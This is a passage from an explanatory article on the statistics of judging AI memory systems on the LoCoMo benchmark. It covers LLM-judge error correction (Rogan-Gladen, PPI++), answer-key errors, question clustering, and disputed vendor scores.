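Someone with access to the answers can usually find the cause of a disagreement between two systems in an afternoon:

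1. **Compare answer lengths.** Count the average number of words per answer for each system and for the references, separately for each type of question. If the answers aren't available, the ratio of BLEU-1 to F1 gives a rough idea. If one system writes much longer answers, shorten all of them with the same prompt and compute F1 again. It is worth running the judge on the shortened answers too, because a drop in judged accuracy would mean that the shortening removed facts.
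2. **Sample the disagreements.** Within the question types where the metrics diverge, sort each system's answers into the four combinations. Then draw about 50 at random from those that the judge accepted with a low F1, and 50 from those that it rejected with a high F1. Add a few from the other two groups, since the judge and F1 can both be wrong.
3. **Grade the sample by hand.** The graders need the question, the reference and the relevant part of the conversation. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict, the F1 score or the name of the system. For each answer, they should note whether it is right and what caused the disagreement, such as a paraphrase, a wrong date or a fault in the answer key.

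If nearly all the accepted answers with a low F1 are right, F1 was penalising wording and the judge's comparison is the better one. If many are wrong, the judge is too lenient, and the next check is whether it was equally lenient to both systems. A sample of 50 can only reveal large differences. If 10 of the 50 are wrong, the true share could plausibly be between 11% and 33%, so finding 10 wrong answers for one system and 14 for the other would not show that the judge favoured either.

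## Can a judged score be turned into an estimate of true accuracy?

Yes, but people have to grade a sample of the answers so that a formula can correct for the judge's errors. With a good judge and 200 answers graded by people, the corrected score of a typical LoCoMo system would have a margin of error of about four or five points. The sample should come from the system being scored, because a judge can make more mistakes on one system's answers than on another's.

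### How the judge's errors change the score

Let θ be the system's true accuracy, q1 the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The judge accepts a share q1 of the right answers and a share 1 − q0 of the wrong ones, so the expected judged accuracy, p, is:

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The formula gives these scores:

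| True accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 25% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 45% |
| 50% | 45% | 15% | 60% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |

With this judge, judged accuracy is too high for systems whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for those above it. At 75%, the judge's two kinds of error cancel out, since it wrongly accepts 7.5% of all answers and wrongly rejects another 7.5%. For any imperfect judge, this crossover is at (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1). As a system's true accuracy rises, the judge has fewer wrong answers to accept by mistake and more right answers to reject by mistake, so its errors go from raising the score to lowering it.

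This judge also makes gaps between systems look smaller. From the top row to the bottom, true accuracy rises by 100 points but judged accuracy by only 60, so a true gap of ten points shows up as six. The factor of 0.6 is Youden's index, q0 + q1 − 1.

### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the judge above, a judged accuracy of 69% gives an estimated true accuracy of (0.69 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 65%.

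Because the formula divides by Youden's index, it magnifies any error in p or q0 when the index is small. If the index is 0, no correction is possible. The formula can also give impossible results, such as −8% for a score of 25% with this judge. Lee and colleagues cut such estimates off at 0% and 100%, but a result far outside that range suggests that the judge's error rates on these answers differ from the ones used in the formula.

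Error rates measured for one judge don't apply to another. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark for memory systems, compared two judges with human grades on 1,543 questions. The judge POLLUX wrongly rejected 37 answers and wrongly accepted 21, which lowered the score by about 1.0 point. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly rejected 11 and wrongly accepted 36, which raised it by about 1.6 points.

Even when error rates come from the right judge, the corrected estimate can be wrong if they were measured on unsuitable data. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two judge models to estimate what share of labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images for testing image recognition. The corrected estimate ranged from 42% to 87%, depending on which image set was used to measure the judges' error rates. With rates measured against the project's human labels, it was 48%.

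### How many answers people have to label

Nobody knows q0 and q1 exactly, so the corrected score is less certain than the raw one. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their confidence interval. Suppose the judge grades n answers, and people label m1 right answers and m0 wrong ones to measure its error rates. The variance of the corrected score is then approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

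The first term is question-sampling error, and the other two come from the limited number of human labels. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to the counts behind q0 and q1, so that a judge that made no errors on 20 labelled answers doesn't look perfect.

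In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, the interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, as it should. An interval that allowed only for the number of questions, and didn't correct for the judge's errors, almost always missed the true accuracy unless that accuracy was close to the crossover.

Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten points wide if the judge from their example gives a raw score of 30% on a very large test. This case is unusually easy because that judge would also give 30% to a system with no right answers, so the interval stops at zero on one side. For a system that is right half the time, the variance formula gives an interval about 18 points wide with 200 labels, and narrowing it to ten points takes about 640.

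Dividing the labels well between right and wrong answers makes the interval narrower. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with ten of each to get a rough idea of the judge's error rates, then setting the ratio of wrong to right answers at about:

m0 / m1 = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q0) / (1 − q1))

The selection has to depend on the human grade. Adding extra answers because the judge rejected them would make its sensitivity look too low.

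Since people have to grade answers anyway, the judge is only worth using if it makes the estimate more precise than their grades alone. Assuming the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers, Lee and colleagues calculate that its sensitivity and specificity, if equal, must both be at least 85%. If both are 90%, using the judge helps for systems with a true accuracy between about 17% and 83%.

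None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two replies, met this condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. LoCoMo judges should be more likely to meet it than the Chatbot Arena judges, because they can compare each answer with a reference.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human grades and uses the judge to adjust them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a version called PPI++:

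θ = human score on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's score on all answers − judge's score on the sample)

Suppose people accept 62% of the 200 answers in a sample, while the judge accepts 68% of the same answers and 70% of all the system's answers. The sample seems to be slightly harder than the full set, so the estimate should be a little above 62%. It is 64% with λ = 1, the original form of the method, and 62% with λ = 0, which leaves the judge out. PPI++ sets λ to minimize the estimate's variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

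The table shows approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for a system with a true accuracy of 65% on 1,540 questions. Each assumes that people have labelled a random sample of 200 answers.

| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | Rogan-Gladen correction | PPI++ | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.89 | ±5.1 | ±4.0 | ±6.6 |
| 0.90 and 0.70 | ±9.2 | ±5.4 | ±6.6 |
| 0.95 and 0.37 | ±15.6 | ±6.1 | ±6.6 |

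PPI++ gives the most precise estimate in every row. With the two weaker judges, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than the 200 human grades alone.

When the labels come from an older system or dataset, the Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage over the original form of prediction-powered inference. It assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled answers and the new ones, but the share of right answers can differ. The original form of prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's errors change the score by the same number of points on both sets. That holds on average if the labelled answers are a random sample of those being scored, but it can fail with reused labels.

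For example, suppose the old labels come from a system with a true accuracy of 75%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The judge's errors cancel out on that system, so the adjustment is zero. A new system with a true accuracy of 50% would then keep its raw score of 60%, while the Rogan-Gladen correction would give 50%.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction for this reason, but they acknowledge that the length or style of answers could change the judge's error rates. On LoCoMo, the kind of mistake a system makes seems to matter a lot.

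### What the Penfield Labs audit found

Penfield Labs tested a LoCoMo judge, GPT-4o-mini with prompts from published evaluations, on deliberately wrong answers. The judge rejected about 89% of answers with a specific error, such as a wrong name or date. It accepted 62.81% of vague answers that were on the right topic but missed every specific detail. Mem0's instruction to accept any answer on the same topic could easily cause this.

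The audit also found 99 errors in the 1,540 reference answers. Penfield has published the full list and the test scripts, so others can check both. But it has a commercial interest in the results, because doubts about LoCoMo could make competitors' high scores look less impressive. In *Milla Jovovich just released an AI memory system*, a critique of a rival project, Penfield discloses that it works on its own memory project. *Penfield Memory*, a listing on the software review site G2, shows a product with a free trial and a paid plan.

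The 63% is the acceptance rate for answers written to be vague, so it shouldn't be used as the judge's error rate for real systems. Chhikara and colleagues report a judged accuracy of 48.4% for A-Mem. A judge that accepted 63% of A-Mem's wrong answers, and at least that share of its right ones, would have scored it at least 63%. Real systems also refuse to answer or give specific wrong answers, and the judge should reject most of those.

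Score differences smaller than 63% can still be meaningful, although Penfield calls them "not interpretable". If the judge accepted 63% of every system's wrong answers and 95% of the right ones, a more accurate system would still have a higher expected score. A ten-point gap in true accuracy would become a gap of about three points in the judged score. The ranking becomes unreliable when the judge accepts a larger share of one system's wrong answers than another's.

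### A hypothetical: two equal systems with scores of 53% and 79%

Suppose two systems are each right half the time, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers from both. System A's errors are all specific, so the judge rejects 89% of them. System B's errors are all vague, and the judge rejects only 37%, rounding the audit's figures. Their expected scores are:

- System A: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 53%
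- System B: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.63 = 79%

System B appears to be 26 points better, although the two systems are equally accurate. System A would have to answer 81% of the questions correctly to reach a judged score of 79% if all its errors were specific.

These are extreme cases, since real systems make both vague and specific errors. But at a true accuracy of 50%, the judged score rises by 2.6 points for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of errors that are vague. That is larger than the two-point gap in judged accuracy between Mem++ and Nemori.

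Correcting each score with the system's own error rates gives the correct figure of 50% for both. Using the wrong rates can give very different results. For example, Mem0's published score of 66.9% would be corrected to 67% with System A's rates and to 12% with System B's.

Penfield's *Proposal* for a new memory benchmark would require the judge to reject more than 95% of deliberately wrong answers. If the judge did this for both kinds of error, the gap between Systems A and B would be at most 2.5 points. The rule would also need a minimum sensitivity, because otherwise a judge that rejected every answer would pass.

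### Why a shared correction can favour the wrong system

Labelling answers from every system is expensive, so it is tempting to measure the judge's error rates on one system and use them for all the others. When two systems share a correction, subtracting one corrected score from the other cancels q0 in the top of the formula and leaves:

corrected gap = raw gap / Youden's index

Youden's index is between 0 and 1 for any useful judge, so the correction widens the gap between the two systems' scores without changing which system is ahead, even if the raw scores rank the wrong one first.

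For example, suppose System A's true accuracy improves to 60% while System B's stays at 50%. System A's raw score would be 61.4%, 17.6 points below System B's, although its true accuracy is 10 points higher. A correction based on labels for System A's answers would put System A 21 points behind, and one based on labels for System B's answers would put it 55 points behind.

Fiedler found the same effect in real data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. The study compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, whose true accuracy is known from the answer key. One third of the questions supplied labels for the corrections, and the other two thirds were for testing. The shared correction used only Qwen's labels. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

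| Subject | True gap | Raw gap | Shared correction | Separate corrections | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points ahead of Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The judge, Mistral Large, had accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge instead, Qwen still wrongly came out ahead, by 11.5 points before the correction and 21.8 points after it.

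Correcting each model with its own error rates removed most of this bias but made the estimates very imprecise. In biology, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points because Youden's index for Gemma's answers was only 0.09. PPI++ did best overall and got the direction of the difference right in three of the four subjects, all but maths, where the models were almost level. In biology, it overestimated Gemma's lead, and its interval of +6 to +24 points just missed the true value. The labelled third of the questions probably happened to favour Gemma, since PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is this poor.

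The raw gap between two models' judged scores can also be right by luck. In law, the judge scored Gemma at 72% and Qwen at 70%, although only 33% and 31% of their answers were right. The judge overestimated both models by almost 40 points, so the errors cancelled out in the comparison.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and Youden's index separately for each model before using a shared correction. A clear difference in Youden's index between models is a warning against the shared correction, but the correction can mislead even without one. In maths, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a lead that seemed statistically clear.

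The judges had a harder task than LoCoMo judges do. They saw a model's reasoning but not its final answer, and had to decide without a reference answer whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. LoCoMo judges should make fewer errors, so the distortions in LoCoMo scores are probably smaller.

They can still be large enough to matter. In *LazyMem*, where people checked every verdict, the published counts imply that the judge accepted about 88% of right answers across the twelve systems and rejected practically all wrong ones. Applying those average rates to three of the systems gives:

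| System | Judge's score | Shared correction | After checking every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoMemory | 68 | 77 | 72 |
| Plain search, top 50 messages | 66 | 75 | 74 |
| LightMem | 47 | 53 | 58 |

The shared correction still ranks NanoMemory above plain search, although the full check ranked it below. The judge accepted about 94% of NanoMemory's right answers, 89% of plain search's and 81% of LightMem's. A correction based on average error rates can't account for these differences, even when the judge and benchmark are the same.

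### Errors in the answer key

The 99 faulty references that Penfield Labs found make up 6.4% of LoCoMo's answer key. They include:

- **Invented facts.** One reference is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and a picture of a red sports car. The model name comes from a search term for the picture, which memory systems never see.
- **Wrong dates.** In a conversation on a Thursday, someone mentions "last Saturday", but the reference gives the date of the Sunday.
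- **Wrong speakers.** In 24 questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong person.

*LazyMem* independently supports the overall rate. Its annotators found 19 wrong references among the 314 questions from two of the ten conversations (6.1%). Other short-answer benchmarks also have errors in their answer keys. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) used language models to check seven English question sets and found errors in 5.1% of the answers overall, with rates from 0.1% in one set to 13.4% in Web Questions.

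If the judge always follows the key, a system that gives the true answer to every LoCoMo question will be marked wrong on 99 of them. It will score 1,441 out of 1,540, or 93.6%, which is Penfield's estimate of the highest possible score.

A system can score above this limit if the judge accepts true answers that conflict with faulty references. If the judge does so 11% of the time, the rate for specific errors in the audit, a perfect system would score 94.3%. At 63%, it would score 97.6%. A system that confuses the speakers could also gain points by matching the reference on some of the 24 questions where the reference has the wrong speaker.

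*Synthius-Mem* reports 94.37% on LoCoMo, slightly above Penfield's ceiling, but the two figures cover different questions. The 94.37% covers 1,813 questions, including 442 adversarial (unanswerable) ones, of which the system got 440 right. It therefore got about 1,271 of the other 1,371 right, or 92.7%, which is below the ceiling.

Even so, *Synthius-Mem*'s score of 92.7% is surprisingly high. If the answer key is wrong on 6.4% of those 1,371 questions, a judge that followed it would reject about 88 answers from a system that was always right. The judge rejected about 100 of *Synthius-Mem*'s answers, so only about 12 of those would be real mistakes. That seems too few for a system that, according to the paper, deliberately discards minor details and scored 57.66% on questions about them. The judge probably accepted some answers that were wrong or that conflicted with a faulty answer in the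 key.

Penfield also uses its ceiling to dismiss the 100% that another memory project, MemPalace, claims on LoCoMo. But that figure appears to measure how often the software found the right part of the conversation, which it can do even when the reference answer is wrong, so the ceiling doesn't apply.

The Rogan-Gladen correction and PPI++ can remove the effect of a faulty answer key only if people grade the labelled sample by checking the answers against the conversation. A true answer that the judge rejected because of a faulty reference then counts as one of the judge's errors, so the corrected score estimates how often the system is right. If people compare each answer only with the reference, the corrected score estimates how often the system agrees with the key, even where the key is wrong.

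## When is a gap between two systems larger than the noise?

Two systems that score around 67% on LoCoMo's 1,540 questions need to be roughly two to three points apart before the gap is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of questions. Because all the questions come from ten conversations, the real threshold may be twice as high. Differences in how two teams ran their tests, which error bars don't include, can produce even larger gaps.

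### The error from having only 1,540 questions

Chhikara and colleagues report an overall judged accuracy of 66.88 ± 0.15 for Mem0 and 68.44 ± 0.17 for its graph version, which also stores how people, places and events are connected. The ± figures measure only how much the scores vary between reruns. The 1.56-point lead is about seven times the combined noise of two single runs, so rerun noise is very unlikely to explain it. But all ten runs used the same questions, so the ± figures can't show how either system would do on different ones.

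Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set that its makers could have asked. The standard error of judged accuracy is then:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of answers accepted and n is the number of questions. For Mem0, the standard error is √(0.6688 × 0.3312 / 1,540), or 1.2 points, eight times the printed ±0.15. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 64.5% to 69.2%.

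The simplest way to judge the gap is to combine the two systems' standard errors, √(1.20² + 1.18²), which comes to 1.69 points. The graph version's lead is smaller than that, and its 95% interval runs from −1.7 to +4.9 points, so the graph version could be slightly worse than plain Mem0 or clearly better.

The noise matters because people choose a memory system for conversations that aren't in LoCoMo. Someone who cares only about these 1,540 questions can ignore it, since the graph version got about 24 more of them right.

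The formula works only for right-or-wrong verdicts. For F1, the standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n. Miller notes that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models also used the right-or-wrong formula for F1, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

Grading the same answers more often doesn't reduce question-sampling error. Having the system answer each question several times helps a little, because it averages out the randomness in individual answers. In an example from Miller, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, four answers per question halve the variance compared with one, and more answers can bring the total reduction to at most two thirds.

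### Comparing the systems question by question

The 1.69-point standard error assumes that the two systems succeed on unrelated sets of questions, but a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired comparison accounts for this by taking the difference between the systems on each question. Questions that both systems get right or both get wrong add nothing to the gap, so it depends only on the questions where their verdicts differ.

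Let b be the number of questions that only the graph version got right, and c the number that only Mem0 got right:

gap = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

The difference b − c is about 24, but Chhikara and colleagues don't report b + c, the number of questions that exactly one of the two systems got right. Suppose it is 200. Then the graph version was right on 112 of those questions and Mem0 on 88, and the standard error of the gap is √200 / 1,540, or about 0.9 points. If the systems were equally good, each of the 200 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 112 to 88 would occur about one time in ten.

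The result depends heavily on the assumed 200:

| Questions with different verdicts | Split | Standard error | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62 to 38 | 0.65 | +0.3 to +2.8 |
| 200 | 112 to 88 | 0.92 | −0.2 to +3.4 |
| 400 | 212 to 188 | 1.30 | −1.0 to +4.1 |
| 674 | 349 to 325 | 1.69 | −1.7 to +4.9 |

The last row matches the unpaired calculation, because about 674 verdicts would differ if the two systems' successes were unrelated. The actual number of differing verdicts is at least 40, since the graph version gained about 32 questions in two categories and lost about eight in the other two. The lead would pass the usual 95% test if fewer than about 150 verdicts differed. That is possible for two versions of the same software, but checking it requires both systems' verdicts on each question.

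*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* reran Mem0 with and without the ability to update and delete stored facts. Judged accuracy was 67.36 with this ability and 69.42 without it, a net gain of 32 questions. The paper reports this as an improvement in accuracy for the setup it tested. But the unpaired 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.2 to +5.3 points, so updating and deleting might still improve accuracy by about a point.

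The same paper's simple search system leads on LoCoMo by 0.95 points with one answering model and 0.65 with another. Those leads amount to about 15 and 10 questions, too few to show that simple search is better. But even a tie would support the paper's main argument, that complex memory systems may be unnecessary, nearly as well as a clear lead would.

Researchers can also use the standard error to plan a test. By Miller's formula, a benchmark has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.8 standard errors. If verdicts differ on 13% of questions, as in the 200-question example, LoCoMo has that chance of detecting a gap of about 2.6 points. Detecting a gap of 1.56 points with the same chance would take about 4,200 questions.

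### Ten conversations

All these calculations treat the questions as independent, but each LoCoMo conversation supplies about 154 of them. A memory system usually builds one store per conversation. If the system confuses the two speakers or stores the wrong dates, it can get many questions about that conversation wrong.

The usual measure of this is the within-conversation correlation, which is 0 if verdicts in the same conversation are no more alike than verdicts in different ones. With conversations of equal size, the standard error grows by a factor of:

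√(1 + (questions per conversation − 1) × correlation)

| Correlation | Factor | Mem0's standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 points |
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 1.9 points |
| 0.02 | 2.0 | 2.4 points |
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 3.5 points |

Nobody seems to have published this correlation for LoCoMo, so the 0.02 is an assumption. Even this small value doubles the standard error, so the 1,540 questions give only about as much precision as 380 independent ones.

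Miller measured the effect on three other benchmarks. The standard error grew by a factor of 1.10 on RACE-H and 3.05 on DROP, which both ask several questions about each passage, and by 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages. Those factors imply correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. LoCoMo's should be much lower, because 154 questions about months of conversation have less in common than a few questions about one passage. However, its groups are much larger, so a low correlation increases the standard error more than it would in smaller groups.

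Other evidence also suggests that published error bars are too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small, so the correct ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

Clustering can change which gaps count as clear. In the Mem0 paper, a model that read the whole conversation scored 72.90, 4.46 points above Mem0's graph version. That gap is 2.7 unpaired standard errors if the questions are independent, but 1.4 if clustering doubles the standard error. Mem0's 18.5-point lead over A-Mem would still be more than five standard errors with the doubled error.

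The noise in a paired comparison depends on how similar the differences between the systems are across questions in the same conversation. A conversation's difficulty cancels out only if it affects both systems equally. If the graph version's 24-question lead consisted of 30 extra right answers in one conversation and a net loss of six across the other nine, it would be poor evidence that the graph version would also do better on an eleventh conversation.

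Miller gives a formula for paired and clustered standard errors, but with only ten clusters the standard error it produces is itself uncertain. It also helps to list the gap for each conversation and count how many each system wins. If the two systems were equally good, one or the other would win all ten about 0.2% of the time, nine or more about 2% of the time, and eight or more about 11% of the time, so eight wins out of ten is weak evidence that one system is better.

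The ten conversations also weren't chosen at random. LoCoMo's first author, Maharana, explained on GitHub (as adymaharana) that the team kept the longest ones from an earlier set of 50. A gap on LoCoMo may therefore not hold for shorter conversations, even if its standard error is small.

### What the category scores can support

Categories have fewer questions, so their standard errors are larger. The table shows Mem0's scores and the graph version's net gain or loss of questions:

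| Name in Mem0's table | Questions | Mem0's score | Printed ± | Standard error | Graph version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open domain | 841 | 72.93 | 0.11 | 1.5 | +23 |
| Temporal | 321 | 55.51 | 0.34 | 2.8 | +8 |
| Single hop | 282 | 67.13 | 0.65 | 2.8 | −4 |
| Multi-hop | 96 | 51.15 | 0.31 | 5.1 | −4 |

As Mem0's overall score showed, the paper's table switches three of LoCoMo's category names. The same question counts reproduce the overall scores of the other five memory systems in the paper, including Zep's 65.99. *Locomo Benchmark for Various Memory Backends*, a project that started from a copy of Mem0's evaluation code, pairs the names and counts in the same way.

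The Mem0 rerun in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* also fits. With LoCoMo's category names, it scored 77.05 on single-hop questions and 53.47 on open-domain ones. These scores are close to Mem0's 72.93 and 51.15 only after switching the names back. *MemChain* (2026) uses another version of the names, with 321 multi-hop and 96 temporal questions.

The confusion changes Mem0's rank in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, which labels its own rerun correctly but copies Mem0's published scores under the wrong category names in its main table. The table puts Mem0 third of 13 memory systems on open-domain questions with GPT-4o-mini, at 72.93. With the correct score of 51.15, it would be ninth.

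Chhikara and colleagues also draw conclusions from gaps that are too small to support them. They suggest that graph memory may be inefficient for complex multi-hop questions because the graph version scored 47.19 to Mem0's 51.15. That gap is about four questions out of 96, and all 96 are actually open-domain questions. Even if the systems' verdicts differed on only those four questions, all four would favour the same system by chance one time in eight. Chhikara and colleagues also call Zep's 0.89-point lead over the graph version on the 841 questions "small but meaningful", but it amounts to seven or eight questions, and the unpaired standard error of the difference is 2.1 points.

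Other category gaps are far beyond the noise. LangMem is 32 points behind Mem0 on temporal questions, nearly nine unpaired standard errors.

Large tables also make false findings more likely. Six systems form 15 pairs, or 60 comparisons across four categories. If all the systems were equally good, about three of those gaps would still pass a 95% significance test. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered method to any number of systems and corrects for the number of comparisons. A simple correction is to divide the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. For 15 pairs, a gap then has to exceed 2.9 standard errors instead of 1.96.

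Weighting the category scores can expose other problems too. In a LoCoMo table from Memori Labs, which makes a competing memory system, LangMem's overall score is 78.05. Its category scores average to 74.2 when weighted by LoCoMo's own question counts, and to 72.5 when weighted using Mem0's switched category names. Both averages differ from the overall score by more than many of the gaps people use such tables to judge.

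### The dispute between Mem0 and Zep

The Mem0 team scored Zep at 65.99, below both versions of Mem0. In response, Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* reported a score of 75.14 from the company's own run. The two scores differ by about 141 questions. Even if the two runs had different verdicts on 600 questions, that gap would be almost six standard errors, so it must come from how the teams ran the test.

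Zep says the Mem0 team made two set-up errors that could have lowered Zep's accuracy. The team gave both speakers the role of "user" in a structure meant for one user and one assistant, and it added the time of each message to the text instead of using Zep's field for it. Chhikara and colleagues mention another possible cause, which is that Zep often failed to answer correctly just after storing a conversation but did considerably better a few hours later. They fairly present this as a drawback of Zep, but it also means that Zep's score depends on how long the tester waits.

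Zep has also changed its own figure. In a correction to its article, the company says it miscalculated its score. Hebb Mind, a memory project that competes with both companies, gives the original claim as 84%. According to the data company Atlan, a recalculation on GitHub put the score at 58.44% before Zep settled on 75.14%.

Zep and Mem0 also describe gaps in relative terms, which makes them sound larger. Zep's "10%" lead over Mem0's graph version is 6.7 percentage points, and Mem0's "26%" improvement over ChatGPT's memory is 14 percentage points.

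Zep and Mem0 both report much higher scores in 2026. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* gives Zep 94.7 and Mem0 91.6, using the same answering prompts and judge for both, which is a much better design than comparing scores from separate papers. The gap is about 48 questions, fewer than the 99 for which Penfield Labs found faulty reference answers. It equals 3.4 unpaired standard errors, but would be only 1.7 if clustering doubled the standard error. Hebb Mind treats the 91.6 as Mem0's own claim and could not reproduce it with Mem0's public code, so it is unclear whether Zep measured that score itself.

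Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* gives Mem0 92.5 and marks Zep's 94.7 as "claimed". It warns that the scores in its table come from different set-ups, and attributes most of the spread to the judge model, the answering model and whether the system reranks what it retrieves. Its example is a comparison by another company, ByteRover, which gives Zep 75.1 and Mem0 66.9. The leaderboard suggests that ByteRover used different models or settings. A simpler explanation is that ByteRover copied the published scores of 75.14 and 66.88 instead of running a new test.

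Other tests show how much each choice can matter:

| Change in procedure | Change in judged accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini instead of GPT-4o-mini as the answering model | +3.6 to +8.6 |
| Lenient instead of strict judge prompt | +4.1 |
| Including the 446 adversarial questions | +3.2 |
| Zep's own set-up instead of the Mem0 team's | +9.2 |

The first row comes from *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* and leaves out Mem0, whose score with GPT-4o-mini is copied from the earlier paper. MemMachine led EverMemOS by 1.4 points with GPT-4o-mini but trailed it by 1.4 points with GPT-4.1-mini. The judge and question rows come from Hebb Mind's tests of its own system. Hebb Mind attributes much of its deficit against Mem0 to its plain answering prompt, but doesn't isolate the prompt's effect.

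Leaving out a few questions can matter too. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) lists 1,520 questions instead of 1,540. If a system scores 78% on those 1,520, its score on all 1,540 could be anywhere from 77.0% to 78.3%.

The two results also differ in how much retrieved text the answering model received. In the 2025 paper, Mem0 gave the model 1,764 tokens of memories per question. On the 2026 leaderboard, the figure is about 7,000, over a quarter of an average LoCoMo conversation, and Mem0 says in its documentation that it normally retrieves the top 200 memories. Some of the rise from 66.9 to 92.5 may therefore come from giving the model more text.

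### What a results table should disclose

To interpret a gap, a reader needs the following, in the table or its notes:

- **Questions:** how many there are in each category, with LoCoMo's category numbers as well as names, and which ones the team left out.
- **The meaning of the ±:** whether it is a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval, and whether the team repeated the grading, the answering or the whole process.
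- **The paired result:** the gap in points, the number of questions that only each system got right, and a standard error that allows for clustering. Miller also recommends giving the correlation between the two systems' scores, which lets readers calculate the paired standard error themselves.
- **The gap in each conversation:** ten numbers are enough to show whether one conversation produced the lead.
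- **Unresolved ranks:** which neighbouring systems the test can't separate, as Ayyagari recommends, and how many comparisons the team made.
- **Procedure:** the answering model and prompt, the judge's version and prompt, and how much text each system retrieved per question.
- **The source of each rival's score:** who ran the system, which version and settings they used, and whether they measured the score or copied it.

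A file with every answer and verdict, labelled by question and conversation, would let readers compute the paired result and the gap in each conversation. For LoCoMo, the file would need only 1,540 rows per system.
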